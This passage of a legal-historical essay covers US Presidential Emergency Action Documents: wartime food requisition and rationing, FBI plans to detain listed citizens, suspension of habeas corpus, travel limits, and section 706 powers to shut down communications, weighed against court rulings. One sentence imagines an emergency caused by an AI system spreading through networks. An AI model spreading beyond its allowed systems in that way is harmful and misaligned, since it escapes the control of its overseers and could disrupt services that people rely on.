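The requisition order comes next. Under the ration, the region eats 750 million kilocalories a day, so the shops will be empty in about 13 days, and officials must get the warehouse food moving before then. Some owners will sell, and a priority order under the Defense Production Act might be enough for them. Others may hold out for a higher price or may have promised the food to customers elsewhere. An official needs the power to requisition food from these owners, and should leave a receipt showing the quantity, quality, date and place.

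The price freeze affects what the government owes. At a frozen price of $1 per 1,000 kilocalories, the warehouse food is worth $20 million. If scarcity would have tripled the price, the owners can argue that they lost $60 million. The Supreme Court decided a similar dispute in 1950, over pepper that the army had requisitioned during the Second World War. It held that the legal ceiling price was generally the right measure of compensation. Under that rule, the owners would probably get $20 million.

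Enforcing the ration would then require staff. According to a 1983 policy paper in the Reagan Library's *FG378 (EMPB) (606607) (3)* (2026), a paid staff of 60,000 administered and enforced direct controls in the Second World War, and 17,000 did so in the Korean War, when the government did not ration consumer goods. The US population was roughly 135 million in the Second World War, so the same proportion here would be about 220 people, not counting warehouse guards.

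Small errors in any of this use up the food quickly.

| What goes wrong | How long the food lasts (illustrative) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 40 days |
| One person in ten draws two rations | About 36 days |
| Looters take a fifth of the warehouse food | About 35 days |
| The region has 600,000 people, not 500,000 | About 33 days |
| The region has 600,000 people and looters take a fifth of the warehouse food | About 29 days |

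The two errors about people come from inadequate records. After an attack, officials would be counting evacuees who moved every day and carried no papers, and Plan D-Minus expected many thousands of people to be traveling in search of relatives. Missing records also harm the owners, because a company that cannot prove what was in its warehouse has a constitutional right to payment but cannot show how much it is owed.

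A shortage of money is a different problem, because a ration card lets someone buy food but does not pay for it. The 1983 paper defended rationing as a way to prevent starvation whether or not people could pay, which in this region would mean giving food away or repaying shopkeepers later. To keep money moving, the Treasury issued Emergency Banking Regulation No. 1 in January 1961, which ordered banks to keep their regular hours unless the area was unsafe or they lacked staff or premises, according to Lefkowitz's *A well-regulated apocalypse*. But open banks are little help if farmers doubt that a government receipt will ever be worth anything. If local farms could supply 100 million kilocalories a day, they would add 200 kilocalories to everyone's daily ration. Farmers who distrust the receipts will barter that food instead, and people with nothing to trade will not get any of it.

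Without police, officials cannot protect the warehouses or punish a shopkeeper who sells to friends. The threat of losing a license also no longer deters shops once they can trade illegally without being caught. Rationing would then depend mostly on whether people believed that their neighbors were getting the same amount and that the next shipment was coming. The planners of 1959 seem to have understood this, since they wrote that in fallout areas, controls on resources would "have little effect until confidence is restored".

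## Orders to detain people, censor news and control communications

Besides the economic orders, the early PEADs included several that would have let the government arrest people, search their homes, stop them at the border or close their telephone exchanges. The best evidence about these orders is the FBI file that contains Alan Belmont's memorandum, but the file ends in January 1979. For later years there are only fragments, mostly from the George W. Bush administration's review.

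| Power | First known order | Last direct evidence | Later clues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detaining enemy aliens | 1958 | 1979 | Possibly the June 2008 memorandum |
| Detaining other "dangerous persons" | 1958 | 1968 | None |
| Suspending habeas corpus | 1958 | 1978 | The June 2008 memorandum |
| Searching people and premises | 1958 | 1968 | None |
| Creating military areas | 1958 | 1961 | A 1978 draft on restoring order |
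| Restricting travel | 1961 | 1978 | Notes on passport law, by 2008 |
| Censoring news | About 1959 | 1960s | None |
| Suspending the *Federal Register* | 1958 | 1961 | National Archives papers, 2004 |
| Controlling communications | Apparently before 2001 | 2008 | None |

A president did not have to use a draft that was on file. Andrew Goodpaster, Eisenhower's staff secretary, told the agencies in June 1958 that the president had approved the first eight documents but had not committed himself to taking the actions in them.

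### The Security Index

The FBI's plan for mass arrests depended on the Security Index, its list of people it considered dangerous enough to arrest in an emergency. Two of the 1958 proclamations would have authorized arrests from the list. A1-7 would have let the FBI arrest enemy aliens (citizens of a hostile country living in the United States) who were in the index, and let the immigration service register and control the rest. A1-8 would have suspended habeas corpus and let the bureau start its Emergency Detention Program. Agents would then have arrested everyone in the index, including American citizens, searched them and their premises, and seized contraband.

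Belmont arranged for this to start quickly. He kept the documents in his office, attached to each a note on what the bureau should do once the president signed it, and made sure the supervisors on extra duty knew where to find them.

In December 1967 William Sullivan, who ran the FBI's domestic intelligence division, wrote that boards appointed by the attorney general would hear each detainee's case, which he described as a constitutional safeguard. He also called the program "drastic" and wrote that courts would not be able to review detention under A1-8. The executive branch would therefore have compiled the list, made the arrests and chosen who decided whether the arrests were justified.

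According to the Brennan Center, past PEADs also included a "general warrant" for the search and seizure of persons and property. The Fourth Amendment, written with general warrants in mind, requires a warrant to describe the particular place to be searched and the particular people or things to be seized. The FBI file shows that the detention program still had search and seizure provisions after a revision in March 1968. There is no direct evidence of such an order after 1968.

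### The secret program and the Emergency Detention Act

Congress had already authorized emergency detention in the Emergency Detention Act of 1950, which let the government hold people who would probably commit espionage or sabotage. The act applied after an invasion, a declaration of war or an insurrection in aid of a foreign enemy. By 1952 the FBI had told the Justice Department that it thought the act too weak, and the bureau continued to plan for a broader program.

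In January 1968 the OLC proposed bringing the secret program into line with the act and putting the suspension of habeas corpus in a separate document. An FBI section chief objected and gave Sullivan a comparison of the two schemes.

| | The FBI's secret program | The 1950 act, as the FBI read it |
|---|---|---|
| Who could be held | Anyone considered potentially dangerous to national defense | People active in espionage or sabotage since 1949, and members of the Communist Party or other groups seeking violent overthrow |
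| Arrest warrants | One master warrant from the attorney general | A separate warrant for each person |
| Searches | Allowed, with seizure of contraband | Not provided for |
| First hearing | Within 45 days | Within 48 hours |
| Rules of evidence | Did not apply | Applied |
| Release before the hearing | No habeas corpus | Bond and habeas corpus available |

The index then held 10,109 names, and the section chief conceded that the act would not cover most of those people. The FBI was thus preparing to arrest thousands of people whom Congress had not allowed the government to detain. The section chief argued that in an emergency "survival as a nation is utmost" and that dangerous people might get out on bond before their hearings. But Congress had written the act for such an emergency and had still chosen to allow bond.

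The OLC seems to have won part of the argument. The Justice Department's proposals of February 1968 based the program on the act and limited any suspension of habeas corpus to particular areas for no more than 30 days. President Johnson approved a new set of documents on March 21. But the FBI had noticed that the drafters interpreted "dangerous" broadly, which could bring many of the people whom the act left out back into the program.

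According to a memorandum of May 7, 1968, the FBI was amending its criteria for the Security Index to match the wider definition of dangerous persons in the new PEAD 6. The definition included terrorists and people who "would interfere with Government operation and defense effort". That wording did not explicitly require violence or work for a foreign power, so an official in 1968 could have argued that it covered someone who organized resistance to the draft.

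The same memorandum describes a plan to divide the index into three priority lists:

- **Priority I** was for leaders of revolutionary and other "subversive" organizations, and for people with a propensity for violence or training in sabotage, espionage or guerrilla warfare.
- **Priority II** was for second-level leaders and others who posed a significant threat from less influential positions.
- **Priority III** was for everyone else in the index.

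The FBI also told its field offices to put "key activists" of the New Left (the student and antiwar movement) in Priority I. Arrests would begin only when the attorney general announced that detaining the people on a given list was in the interest of national defense.

Johnson had asked for plans suited to a "light" or "limited" nuclear attack. The FBI replied that it needed no separate plan because the lists allowed it to arrest fewer people in a smaller crisis. This approach was more restrained than arresting all 10,109 people at once, but it also made the program easier to use. The March documents were meant for a massive surprise nuclear attack, but by May the bureau was also writing about "extreme emergency."

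### Repeal, and orders without a list

Congress repealed the Emergency Detention Act in September 1971. The repealing law also barred the United States from imprisoning or detaining a citizen except under an act of Congress. A president who wanted to revive the old program for citizens would therefore need another statute or would have to claim that the Constitution overrides the ban.

A broadly worded statute may satisfy the ban. In 2004 a majority of Supreme Court justices accepted that Congress's 2001 authorization to use force allowed the government to hold a citizen captured in Afghanistan. The ban also does not protect foreigners, whom the government can detain in wartime under the Alien Enemies Act of 1798. The PEAD on enemy aliens, number 5 in the 1970s, covered "natives, citizens, denizens, or subjects" of the hostile nation, words the drafters took almost exactly from the 1798 act.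 This order had a much firmer legal basis than the one against "dangerous persons".

Repeal left the FBI unsure what to do under the remaining orders. In June 1972 the Justice Department asked for a monthly list of the foreigners in the Administrative Index, which had replaced the Security Index. The department was supposed to choose whom to arrest under PEAD 5, but the FBI never received the department's instructions. The bureau abolished the new index in January 1976. In March it told the department that it could no longer readily produce a list of enemy aliens, or of citizens whose travel might threaten national security. It added that interning a whole nationality, as the government had done with Japanese Americans, would be of "questionable legitimacy".

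In January 1979 the bureau told the department that it kept lists of people only for current investigations and would not compile one for PEADs unless the attorney general specifically ordered it to.

By then a president could still have signed the order on enemy aliens, but agents would have had to work out whom to arrest, which is a real obstacle in the first days after an attack. This would probably be easier now, because immigration and travel records are electronic and officials could search them by nationality in minutes if the computers still worked. Some journalists have reported that a modern successor to the index holds millions of names, but no public official record confirms this.

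### Whether a habeas corpus order survived to 2008

The last direct evidence of a PEAD suspending habeas corpus dates from October 1978, when the FBI reviewed PEAD 21, a draft executive order for a temporary suspension, and had no comment. The draft probably went into the May 1980 revision of Plan D. The 1978 drafts had moved enemy aliens from PEAD 5 to PEAD 15, and by May 1980 PEAD 5 was the order creating the Office of Defense Resources, which suggests that the 1978 drafts were for the 1980 set.

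The evidence after 1980 is indirect. The OLC wrote a new set of PEADs in 1989 and may have kept, narrowed or dropped the habeas order. The next evidence is the June 2008 memorandum on revising a Justice Department PEAD after a Supreme Court opinion. The Brennan Center took the opinion to be *Boumediene v. Bush*, decided on June 12.

*Boumediene* is the most likely opinion, but the official may have meant another from that month. On the same day, in *Munaf v. Geren*, the court ruled on whether American citizens held by U.S. forces in Iraq could seek habeas corpus. If the official meant *Munaf*, the document still probably concerned detention. On June 26, in *District of Columbia v. Heller*, the court recognised an individual right to own guns, which might affect an order on seizing weapons. *Heller* fits only if the official was writing in the last days of June.

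The evidence that a PEAD suspended habeas corpus is weaker than the evidence that one covered detention. In the 1970s the Justice Department was also responsible for the order on enemy aliens. If that order survived, *Boumediene* would be at least as relevant to it as to a suspension of habeas corpus, since the prisoners in the case were foreigners whom the government held as enemies. Some PEAD on detention therefore very likely existed in 2008, and the odds that one suspended habeas corpus are perhaps slightly better than even. Nobody outside the government knows what the OLC's revision changed.

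*Toward Comprehensive Reform of America's Emergency Law Regime* (Thronson, 2013) states the point more firmly, listing the unilateral suspension of habeas corpus among the powers that PEADs and similar procedures "confer" on a president. But the latest direct evidence of a PEAD suspending habeas corpus was then 35 years old, and PEADs are drafts, which cannot confer powers. Goitein (2022) told a House subcommittee in *Examining Potential Reforms of Emergency Powers* that the Constitution gives Congress the power to suspend habeas corpus.

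### Military areas and the question of hidden military orders

In September 1958 the Justice Department asked the FBI to comment on three more draft proclamations, which offered two ways to govern places where civil authority had collapsed.

The military version, A1-42, put the secretary of defense in charge of public order in designated areas. The secretary could also create military areas and decide who could enter, stay or leave. The wartime order behind the removal of Japanese Americans had granted the same kind of power. Civilian courts could continue to work unless they materially interfered with "military necessity", but habeas corpus would be suspended for people detained under the proclamation.

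The civilian version, A1-69, gave control to the head of the Office of Civil and Defense Mobilization, with soldiers assisting. It required the office to take over as small an area as practicable and return it to local control as soon as it could. It also suspended habeas corpus, and a companion document, A1-70, added the military areas. A1-70 was among the approved documents that reached the FBI in January 1961, so the planners may have preferred the civilian version.

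The FBI asked only that nobody else take control of its agents. It did not comment on suspending habeas corpus or on the power to exclude people from their homes.

William Arkin thinks the military orders are probably more highly classified than the papers in the Bush library. He called this missing part the "black side", according to the Brennan Center. He may be right, but at least some orders of this kind were once in the ordinary collection. FBI officials read A1-42 in 1958, and in 1978 they read a draft PEAD 20 that directed the secretary of defense to restore law and order where it had broken down. If all such orders are now more highly classified, officials must have moved them after 1978. Alternatively, the ordinary collection may still contain orders like PEAD 20, while a separate one contains orders for military operations that the FBI had no reason to see.

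### Travel and enemy diplomats

In January 1961 the FBI received two travel proclamations. A1-98 required anyone entering or leaving the country to have a valid passport or permit, unless officials exempted them, and let the attorney general delay a foreigner's journey while the secretary of state reviewed it. The stricter A1-99 stopped everyone at the border until officials decided that their journey was consistent with the national interest.

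By 1976, PEAD 11 generally limited travel across the border to people on official business, with exceptions for American refugees coming home and foreigners returning to their own countries. It also let the attorney general temporarily cancel a citizen's passport if there was reason to believe the trip would harm national security or public safety. A 1978 draft, PEAD 18, let the attorney general set stricter document requirements for citizens and foreigners alike.

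Ordinary law now allows part of this. Since 1978 a statute has required most citizens to carry a valid passport when they leave or enter the country, even in peacetime. The government therefore doesn't need a secret order to largely prevent someone from leaving by air, because it can cancel their passport.

Bush officials were still interested in passport restrictions during their review. The Brennan Center found that their papers highlighted a 1978 law that lets the government restrict the use of passports because of war, armed hostilities or imminent danger to travelers. Presidents have used the law to limit travel to particular countries, including Libya and North Korea. The papers do not show that a PEAD would have closed the borders to everyone, as A1-99 would have.

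A separate series of orders dealt with enemy diplomats. A1-28, which the FBI received in February 1959, let the secretary of state decide which countries' representatives to control after an attack. The FBI immediately noticed that the State Department planned to take enemy staff at the United Nations into protective custody, although the order authorized only "protection, surveillance, and control" for them. The bureau ended its program for detaining diplomats in 1978 because it conflicted with the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations, which requires a country to let enemy diplomats leave even in wartime. The treaty had been in force for the United States since 1972.

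### Section 706 and the internet

The communications orders have the clearest statutory basis. Section 706 of the Communications Act, which Congress expanded during the Second World War, lets the president close or take over "any facility or station for wire communication". The president must first proclaim a state or threat of war involving the United States. The government must compensate the owners, and the power ends no later than six months after the war or threat does. Some writers call it section 606, its number in the United States Code.

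Officials had probably prepared orders on communications long before the Bush review. The 1972–73 *War Emergency Readiness Plan* of the White House's Office of Telecommunications Policy required staff to make sure at the first alert that "emergency action documents" were available. These probably included PEADs, though the office may have had its own action documents.

The Brennan Center found that Bush officials reviewed at least one PEAD implementing section 706, which seems to have existed before they took office, and apparently added three more. The public does not know what any of the four would order. One could shut down networks, but section 706 also lets the president give defense messages priority over other traffic, which would be much less alarming. An order could also delegate the president's powers to an official whose telephones still worked.

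The main legal dispute is whether "wire communication" includes the internet. The wording favors including it. The act defines the term as the transmission of "writing, signs, signals, pictures, and sounds of all kinds" by wire, cable or a similar connection, together with the equipment and services involved, and internet traffic crosses the country by cable. One Bush official called the provision "very broad" in a handwritten note, and the papers also describe it as reaching beyond "common carriers", companies such as telephone operators that must serve everyone. Regulators did not treat cable internet providers as common carriers at the time, so officials may well have had those providers in mind.

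The case against reading the section to allow an internet shutdown rests on what Congress intended and what courts would accept. The legislators who expanded the section in 1942 were thinking of telephones and telegrams, and closing an exchange then did not cut people off from their bank, newspaper and doctor all at once. Courts have also become reluctant to find enormous powers in old or general wording. In 2023, for example, the Supreme Court refused to let President Biden cancel student debt under a law on relief during emergencies. Even if "wire" is defined broadly, a shutdown would raise a First Amendment problem because it would stop a vast amount of lawful speech.

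A president could probably use section 706 to take over a particular cable or exchange during a war. An order to close most of the internet would be far more legally doubtful, but a court might not rule until after the shutdown had caused harm, especially if the court's own network was down.

Healy (2024), in *Restoring Congressional Oversight over Emergency Powers*, noted that people have described the provision as a potential internet "kill switch". The internet has no single control. Thousands of companies run its networks, and officials would have to send them orders and rely on them to obey. The government could do great harm by closing a few large exchanges, but it could not turn off the whole internet at once.

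The argument about wires also leaves out a separate part of section 706, which lets a president close or take over radio stations after proclaiming a national emergency, even without a threat of war. Mobile phones depend on radio, so this part could be used to disconnect many people even if "wire communication" meant only telephones and telegraphs. It would also be easier to invoke than the part on wires in an emergency with no foreign enemy, such as an AI system spreading through networks.

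Congress has little control over how long such a proclamation lasts. Section 706 lets Congress end the power over wires early by a resolution that the president does not have to sign. But in 1983, in a case Healy discusses, the Supreme Court held that Congress cannot overturn executive action that way. Congress would now probably have to pass a new law, with enough votes to override a veto.

### News and official notices

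Much less is known about censorship than about detention. Plan D-Minus would have created a censorship agency at H-hour, and the Brennan Center lists "censorship of news reports" among the actions that past PEADs authorized. The FBI did not describe any such order in its file, so it is unclear whether an editor would have needed permission to print a story, or what the penalty for printing it would have been.

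The secret censorship order may have followed the model of the Second World War, when the Office of Censorship opened mail and checked cables that crossed the border, while newspapers and radio stations at home followed a voluntary code. Theodore Koop, Eisenhower's choice to run the new agency, had worked in that office. The draft Defense Resources Act also limited censorship to communications crossing the border, but officials wrote it for lesser crises, and the secret order may have gone further. Compulsory censorship of the domestic press would have been a much larger step than anything the wartime office did, and much harder to reconcile with the First Amendment.

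The order suspending the *Federal Register* had a better legal basis. A statute lets the president suspend publication after an attack or threatened attack if printing is impracticable or would not give the public proper notice. The president must then set up another system, which can use newspapers or radio. The 1958 order, A1-59, set up such a system, and officials issued a revised version in January 1961.

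The government would have needed a substitute for printed publication if the printing office in Washington no longer existed, but using one would have made the other orders harder to check. Someone arrested at home or turned back at a port might have known the rules only from a radio announcement. A lawyer in another city would have needed the full text to tell whether the order covered that person.

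## Whether a president may lawfully issue such orders

Signing a PEAD gives a president no power beyond what a statute or the Constitution supplies. People who warn about PEADs sometimes overlook this. A column in The Nation (2026) reported fears that Donald Trump might use PEADs around the midterm elections to suspend the constitutional order, and described the documents as existing "outside of the regular legislative and legal framework". Officials draft PEADs out of public view, but a signed one would have to pass the same legal tests as any other order.

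Thronson suggested that declaring a national emergency may "activate" the documents. But a declaration makes only statutory powers available, so it would not strengthen the legal basis for a PEAD that relies on any other power.

### The steel seizure case

The usual test comes from a 1952 dispute. During the Korean War, Harry Truman ordered his commerce secretary to seize most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. He reported the seizure to Congress twice in two weeks, and Congress took no action. The government argued that even a brief stoppage would endanger the nation and that Truman had "inherent power" to prevent one. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled against him, six to three.

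Robert Jackson, a former attorney general and one of the six justices in the majority in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Company v. Sawyer*, wrote a separate opinion that sorts a president's actions by their relation to Congress. A president who acts with Congress's express or implied authorization has the most power, and courts will presume that the action is lawful. A president who acts where Congress has neither granted nor denied authority is in a "zone of twilight", and the result may depend more on events than on legal theory. A president who acts against the expressed or implied will of Congress has the least power and can win only if the Constitution puts the matter beyond Congress's control.

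Jackson decided that Truman had acted against the will of Congress. No statute expressly banned the seizure, but Congress had passed laws providing other ways to take over a plant or deal with a strike, and Truman had used none of them.

The Supreme Court still uses this framework. In *Zivotofsky v. Kerry* (2015), which Fisher covers in *Sources and Limits for Presidential Power*, the president won even though he had defied a statute. But that case was about recognizing foreign governments, a power the court found belongs to the president alone, and few PEADs would have such a basis. Fisher also points out that Jackson was inconsistent about checking the executive, sometimes deferring to officials in wartime.

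The known kinds of PEAD fall very unevenly across Jackson's categories.

| Order | Most relevant law | Relation to Congress |
|---|---|---|
| Detaining enemy aliens | Alien Enemies Act, in a declared war or an invasion | With |
| Replacing the *Federal Register* | Statute on publication after an attack | With |
| Taking over a telephone exchange | Section 706, in war or a threat of war | With |
| Creating an emergency economic agency | Defense Production Act, for some of its work | Partly with, partly without |
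| Freezing prices and rationing consumer goods | None | Without, and arguably against |
| Detaining listed citizens | The 1971 ban on detention without an act of Congress | Against |
| Declaring martial law | Statutes limiting the use of troops at home | Against |
| Searching under a general warrant | Fourth Amendment | Congress could not authorize it either |

The price freeze is hard to classify. The Defense Production Act now expressly withholds the power to control wages or prices unless Congress first approves it by joint resolution, so a judge could reasonably conclude that Congress meant to keep that decision for itself. Congress also let its last broad law on such controls expire, but that might mean only that it saw no current need for one.

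### Who may suspend habeas corpus

The Constitution's Suspension Clause allows habeas corpus to be suspended only "when in cases of rebellion or invasion the public safety may require it". A pandemic or a failed power grid would not qualify, however deadly.

The Suspension Clause does not specify who may suspend habeas corpus, but it is in Article I, which sets out the powers of Congress and the limits on them. In England, where the writ originated, Parliament had controlled suspension. In the 1787 drafting, Charles Pinckney proposed a version that expressly limited suspension "by the Legislature", but the final text left those words out. Defenders of presidential suspension can point to the omission, but it is weak evidence because the drafters also moved the clause from the part on courts to the article on Congress.

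In April 1861, while Congress was out of session and Maryland secessionists were cutting the railroad to Washington, Abraham Lincoln authorized his commanding general to suspend the writ of habeas corpus along the line to Philadelphia. On May 25, soldiers arrested John Merryman, a Maryland farmer and militia officer whom they suspected of burning bridges, and held him at Fort McHenry.

Chief Justice Roger Taney ordered the fort's commander to bring Merryman to court, and the commander refused. In *Ex parte Merryman*, Taney ruled that only Congress could suspend the writ. He admitted that the army was too strong for him to enforce his ruling and had a copy sent to Lincoln, who did not release Merryman. Taney was acting alone, so his opinion does not bind later courts as a Supreme Court decision would.

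Lincoln answered on July 4, when Congress met in the special session he had called. He argued that the Constitution did not specify who held the power, that the clause was plainly meant for dangerous emergencies, and that the framers could not have wanted the danger to run its course until Congress assembled. This is still the best argument for presidential suspension, but it justifies the power only until Congress can meet.

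Vladeck (2007) writes in *The Field Theory* that scholars have long disagreed about *Merryman* because both sides have strong arguments. Taney had the stronger argument from the Constitution's text and structure. Congress approved Lincoln's suspension implicitly in August 1861, when it ratified his military orders, and explicitly in the Habeas Corpus Act of March 1863. Dueholm writes in *Lincoln's Suspension of the Writ of Habeas Corpus* that the suspensions were effective against opponents of the war but that their constitutional basis was uncertain.

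The 1863 act authorized Lincoln to suspend the writ of habeas corpus during the rebellion, but it did not let him keep prisoners' names from the courts. Where civilian courts were working, his officials had to give judges lists of the political prisoners they held. If a grand jury ended its session without indicting a prisoner, the judge could order the prisoner's release on an oath of loyalty.

A military commission sentenced Lambdin Milligan, an Indiana lawyer, to death for conspiring against the Union. In *Ex parte Milligan* (1866), the Supreme Court ordered his release. All nine justices agreed that the commission had no authority to try him, and five added that not even Congress could have given it that authority while Indiana's civilian courts were open. The majority called the Constitution "a law for rulers and people, equally in war and in peace".

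*Milligan* is less absolute than that phrase suggests. The majority accepted that if war had actually closed the courts, an army could govern the area of fighting until they reopened. A president could rely on this exception in a destroyed city, but not in an undamaged one where judges were still working. The majority also explained that suspending habeas corpus does not stop a prisoner from asking for the writ, and that a judge must still decide whether the suspension covers that person.

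*Boumediene v. Bush* (2008) made it harder to get around the Suspension Clause. Congress had passed a law removing habeas corpus for prisoners at Guantanamo Bay, but the Supreme Court held that they were still entitled to it because Congress had neither suspended the writ nor provided an adequate substitute. If Congress cannot remove the remedy without a valid suspension, a president will have difficulty doing so by executive order.

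The prisoners gained less from the ruling than its terms suggested. According to a Federal Bar Association article (2012), the appeals court in Washington had "essentially nullified" the ruling with rules that made release almost impossible. Prisoners may have their cases heard in court and still have little chance of release.

A suspension law passed in peacetime for a president to use after an attack might not solve the problem either. In *Suspension and Delegation* (2014), Amy Coney Barrett, then a law professor and now a Supreme Court justice, argued that Congress itself must decide that an invasion or rebellion has occurred. She concluded that most of the suspension acts Congress had passed were unconstitutional because it had passed them before any invasion or rebellion.

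### The case for inherent power

Almost everyone accepts that a president may use force against a sudden attack without waiting for Congress. In 1787 the Constitutional Convention changed Congress's power to "make" war into a power to "declare" it, partly so that a president could repel such attacks. In 1863 the Supreme Court upheld Lincoln's blockade of Southern ports, which he had ordered while Congress was out of session. The Court wrote that a president must meet an invasion with force without waiting for legislation. Banks (2017), in *Soldiers on the Home Front*, agrees that this power exists but writes that its precise limits are unknown.

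Executive branch lawyers in the 1950s wanted to extend the president's power as commander in chief well beyond fighting. In the steel seizure case, they argued that Truman could combine this power with his powers as chief executive, and they stressed that the seizure was temporary and that he had reported it to Congress within a day. They lost, but seven years later Plan D-Minus still relied on the president's "extraordinary powers" for orders that no statute covered.

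Eisenhower had gone further in Operation Alert, a June 1955 drill that simulated Soviet bombs hitting 61 American cities. According to Smith and Cotter (1960), in *Powers of the President During Crises*, he responded by suspending habeas corpus and declaring a mock martial law across the country. Banks reports that the other participants were astonished, because the federal agencies had rehearsed quite different plans. The drill is good evidence of the powers a president might claim under pressure, but it does not show that those powers are lawful.

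Some scholars of the period supported a broad emergency power. Edward Corwin, the leading authority on the presidency, described one in the 1957 edition of his textbook. Smith and Cotter found that democratic theorists had long assumed that a state in danger must hand power to a temporary "constitutional dictatorship". Charles Fairman, an expert on military rule, accepted the need for a full plan to govern after an atomic attack in a paper they cite, but he insisted on restoring civilian government as soon as possible.

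John Yoo and William Barr have made similar arguments more recently. Fletcher, in *Roosevelt's "Limited" National Emergency*, quotes a 2019 speech in which Barr, then attorney general, claimed that a president has the power to act in urgent situations where the law is "either silent or inadequate". The word "inadequate" is important because a president who acts on that basis may be acting against Congress, not just without it.

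The argument is most persuasive when Congress cannot meet. In the steel case, Congress was in session and could have given Truman the power he wanted. After an attack that killed most of its members, Congress could not pass a law to feed the survivors, and people would die while the president waited for one. The president could act, record what was done, and submit it to Congress for approval once Congress could meet again, as Lincoln did. Jackson left some room for this. He wrote that he would allow presidents the "widest latitude" in using force against the outside world, and that Truman's mistake was to turn his military power inward in a labor dispute.

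### The case against it

Jackson nevertheless rejected a general emergency power. He wrote that the framers knew what emergencies were, and that apart from the Suspension Clause they made no express provision for extraordinary authority in a crisis. He suspected that they feared such powers would "tend to kindle emergencies". He compared Germany, where presidents could suspend rights on their own authority and did so more than 250 times in 13 years before Hitler, with wartime Britain, where ministers had enormous powers but Parliament could dismiss them. He concluded that emergency powers are compatible with free government only if someone other than the executive controls them.

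If a crisis arises while Congress is away, the Constitution lets the president call both houses into session on "extraordinary Occasions". Saikrishna Prakash, whose work Fletcher cites, takes this as evidence that emergency powers belong to Congress, because a president who already had them would have less need to summon it. Eisenhower's planners had prepared for such a session. Burr (2025), a historian of nuclear weapons, found that the satchel a military aide carried for the president held a document calling Congress into special session along with the emergency orders, which included a draft order suspending habeas corpus. The president could have used the first document to convene Congress and ask it to suspend habeas corpus itself.

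Past practice also supports inherent presidential power less than its defenders suggest. Franklin Roosevelt declared a "limited" national emergency in September 1939 without citing any statute, but Fletcher uses the papers of Roosevelt's lawyers to show that they relied on powers Congress had already delegated. They also assumed that courts could check whether the facts amounted to an emergency.

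Roosevelt was bolder in September 1942, when he told Congress that if it did not repeal parts of a price control law by October 1, he would treat them as repealed. Congress passed a new law almost at once, so no court had to decide whether he could have carried out the threat. In the view of Smith and Cotter, presidents much more often cooperate with Congress, and resort to inherent power only where Congress has failed to provide for an emergency in advance.

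If an attack prevents Congress from meeting, its powers do not pass to the president. Congress could not pass new laws, but existing ones would remain in force, so an order that conflicted with them before the attack would still conflict with them afterward. The president would also decide whether Congress could meet, and would have a strong reason to conclude early that it could not and to delay reconsidering.

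A president probably has a narrow inherent power to resist an attack and keep survivors alive until Congress can act. That power might cover moving grain from a warehouse without the owner's consent, or keeping people out of a contaminated area. The power is much harder to extend to imprisoning citizens who have not joined the attack, because Congress has forbidden that and the Constitution has a separate rule for it.

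### An order to detain citizens on the day of an attack

Suppose that nuclear weapons destroy six American cities one morning. That afternoon the president signs a PEAD suspending habeas corpus and ordering the FBI to detain 3,000 citizens named on a list. Agents arrest an engineer in Denver, which is undamaged. Her file shows that she organized protests against an earlier war and gave money to a group sympathetic to the attacking country, but it contains no evidence of a crime.

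No statute supports the arrest. Congress has repealed the Emergency Detention Act, and the Alien Enemies Act does not apply to citizens. Ordinary criminal law requires probable cause to believe she committed an offense. If Congress had already authorized force against the attacking country, the government would cite the Supreme Court's 2004 decision about the citizen captured in Afghanistan. That case differs because soldiers captured him in a combat zone and she was arrested at home.

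Judges have disagreed about cases closer to hers. The government arrested José Padilla, a citizen, at a Chicago airport in 2002 and held him in military custody as an enemy combatant. One appeals court ruled that the 1971 ban protected him, but another later ruled that the authorization to use force overrode it. The Supreme Court never settled the question. Officials accused Padilla of plotting with al-Qaeda, but they accuse the engineer only of having the wrong opinions and friends, so the 1971 ban almost certainly forbids detaining her unless Congress passes a new law.

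The federal court in Denver is open, so she or a relative can ask it for a writ of habeas corpus. The judge would normally require the government to answer within three days, or within 20 if there was good reason for delay. The government would reply that the president has suspended the privilege, and what happens next would depend on Congress.

If Congress can meet, the government should lose, and the judge should order the engineer's release. A nuclear strike by a foreign state probably counts as an "invasion", although no court has decided whether missiles are enough without troops. But a president cannot rely even on Lincoln's argument when legislators could vote the next day.

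Congress could change the result by suspending the writ. Barrett says suspension empowers the president to hold suspects indefinitely, though other scholars think it only removes the remedy and leaves an unlawful detention unlawful. Congress could limit the suspension to certain places, set an end date and, as it did in 1863, require officials to give judges a list of prisoners. Under *Milligan*, the Denver judge would still have to decide whether the law covered the engineer. If Congress met and chose not to suspend the writ, the president would have almost no argument left.

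Suppose that Washington is one of the six cities and too few members of Congress survive for it to meet. The 1971 ban is still in force, but Lincoln's argument is much stronger because nobody else can suspend the writ. A judge who follows Taney would order the engineer's release, while one who follows Lincoln might let the president hold people briefly if evidence connects them to the attack. Even then, the engineer should go free, because the government has no such evidence and public safety can hardly require her imprisonment.

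She might stay in prison anyway. Banks writes that judges have always been reluctant to second-guess the military in wartime, and a judge with no reliable news from the rest of the country may prefer to postpone the case. The FBI or the army might also ignore an order to release her, as the commander at Fort McHenry did in 1861. If she were held in a district where no court could sit, petitioning would be harder still, since prisoners generally have to file in the district where they are confined. Her only hearing might then be before a board chosen by the officials who arrested her.

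A lawsuit after her release would probably bring her little. In 2017 the Supreme Court refused to let people detained after the September 11 attacks sue senior officials for damages over the policy that kept them in harsh conditions. Congress could also pass a law protecting officials from such lawsuits, as it did in 1863.

The courts may act slowly, as they did during the Second World War. In January 1942 Attorney General Francis Biddle told a congressman that he knew of no way to intern American citizens of Japanese descent unless the writ of habeas corpus was suspended. Congress did not suspend it, but the government interned them anyway, and the Supreme Court took until December 1944 to rule that officials could not hold a citizen they admitted was loyal. *Courts and the Executive in Wartime*, a comparison of internment in the United States and Britain, treats this record as a reason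 for judges to be skeptical when an administration demands deference on national security.

### Martial law and the power to resist it

Martial law would go much further than the engineer's arrest, because soldiers would replace the officials and judges who might help her. Goitein told a Senate committee in 2024 that a 2020 Brennan Center study had concluded that current law does not authorize a president to impose it. The Posse Comitatus Act generally bars the army from enforcing civilian law. The Insurrection Act allows exceptions, but troops used under it normally help civilian government rather than replace it. Banks calls the broader claim that a commander in chief may use troops at home in any emergency "legally extremely doubtful".

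Banks also reports that the Cold War plan for a nuclear attack apparently included a draft order for martial law, numbered 21. In the FBI's records from 1978, PEAD 21 was a temporary suspension of habeas corpus, a narrower measure. Either the number was assigned to different orders at different times, or someone has confused the two. The FBI's description is more reliable for 1978, because its officials had the draft in front of them.

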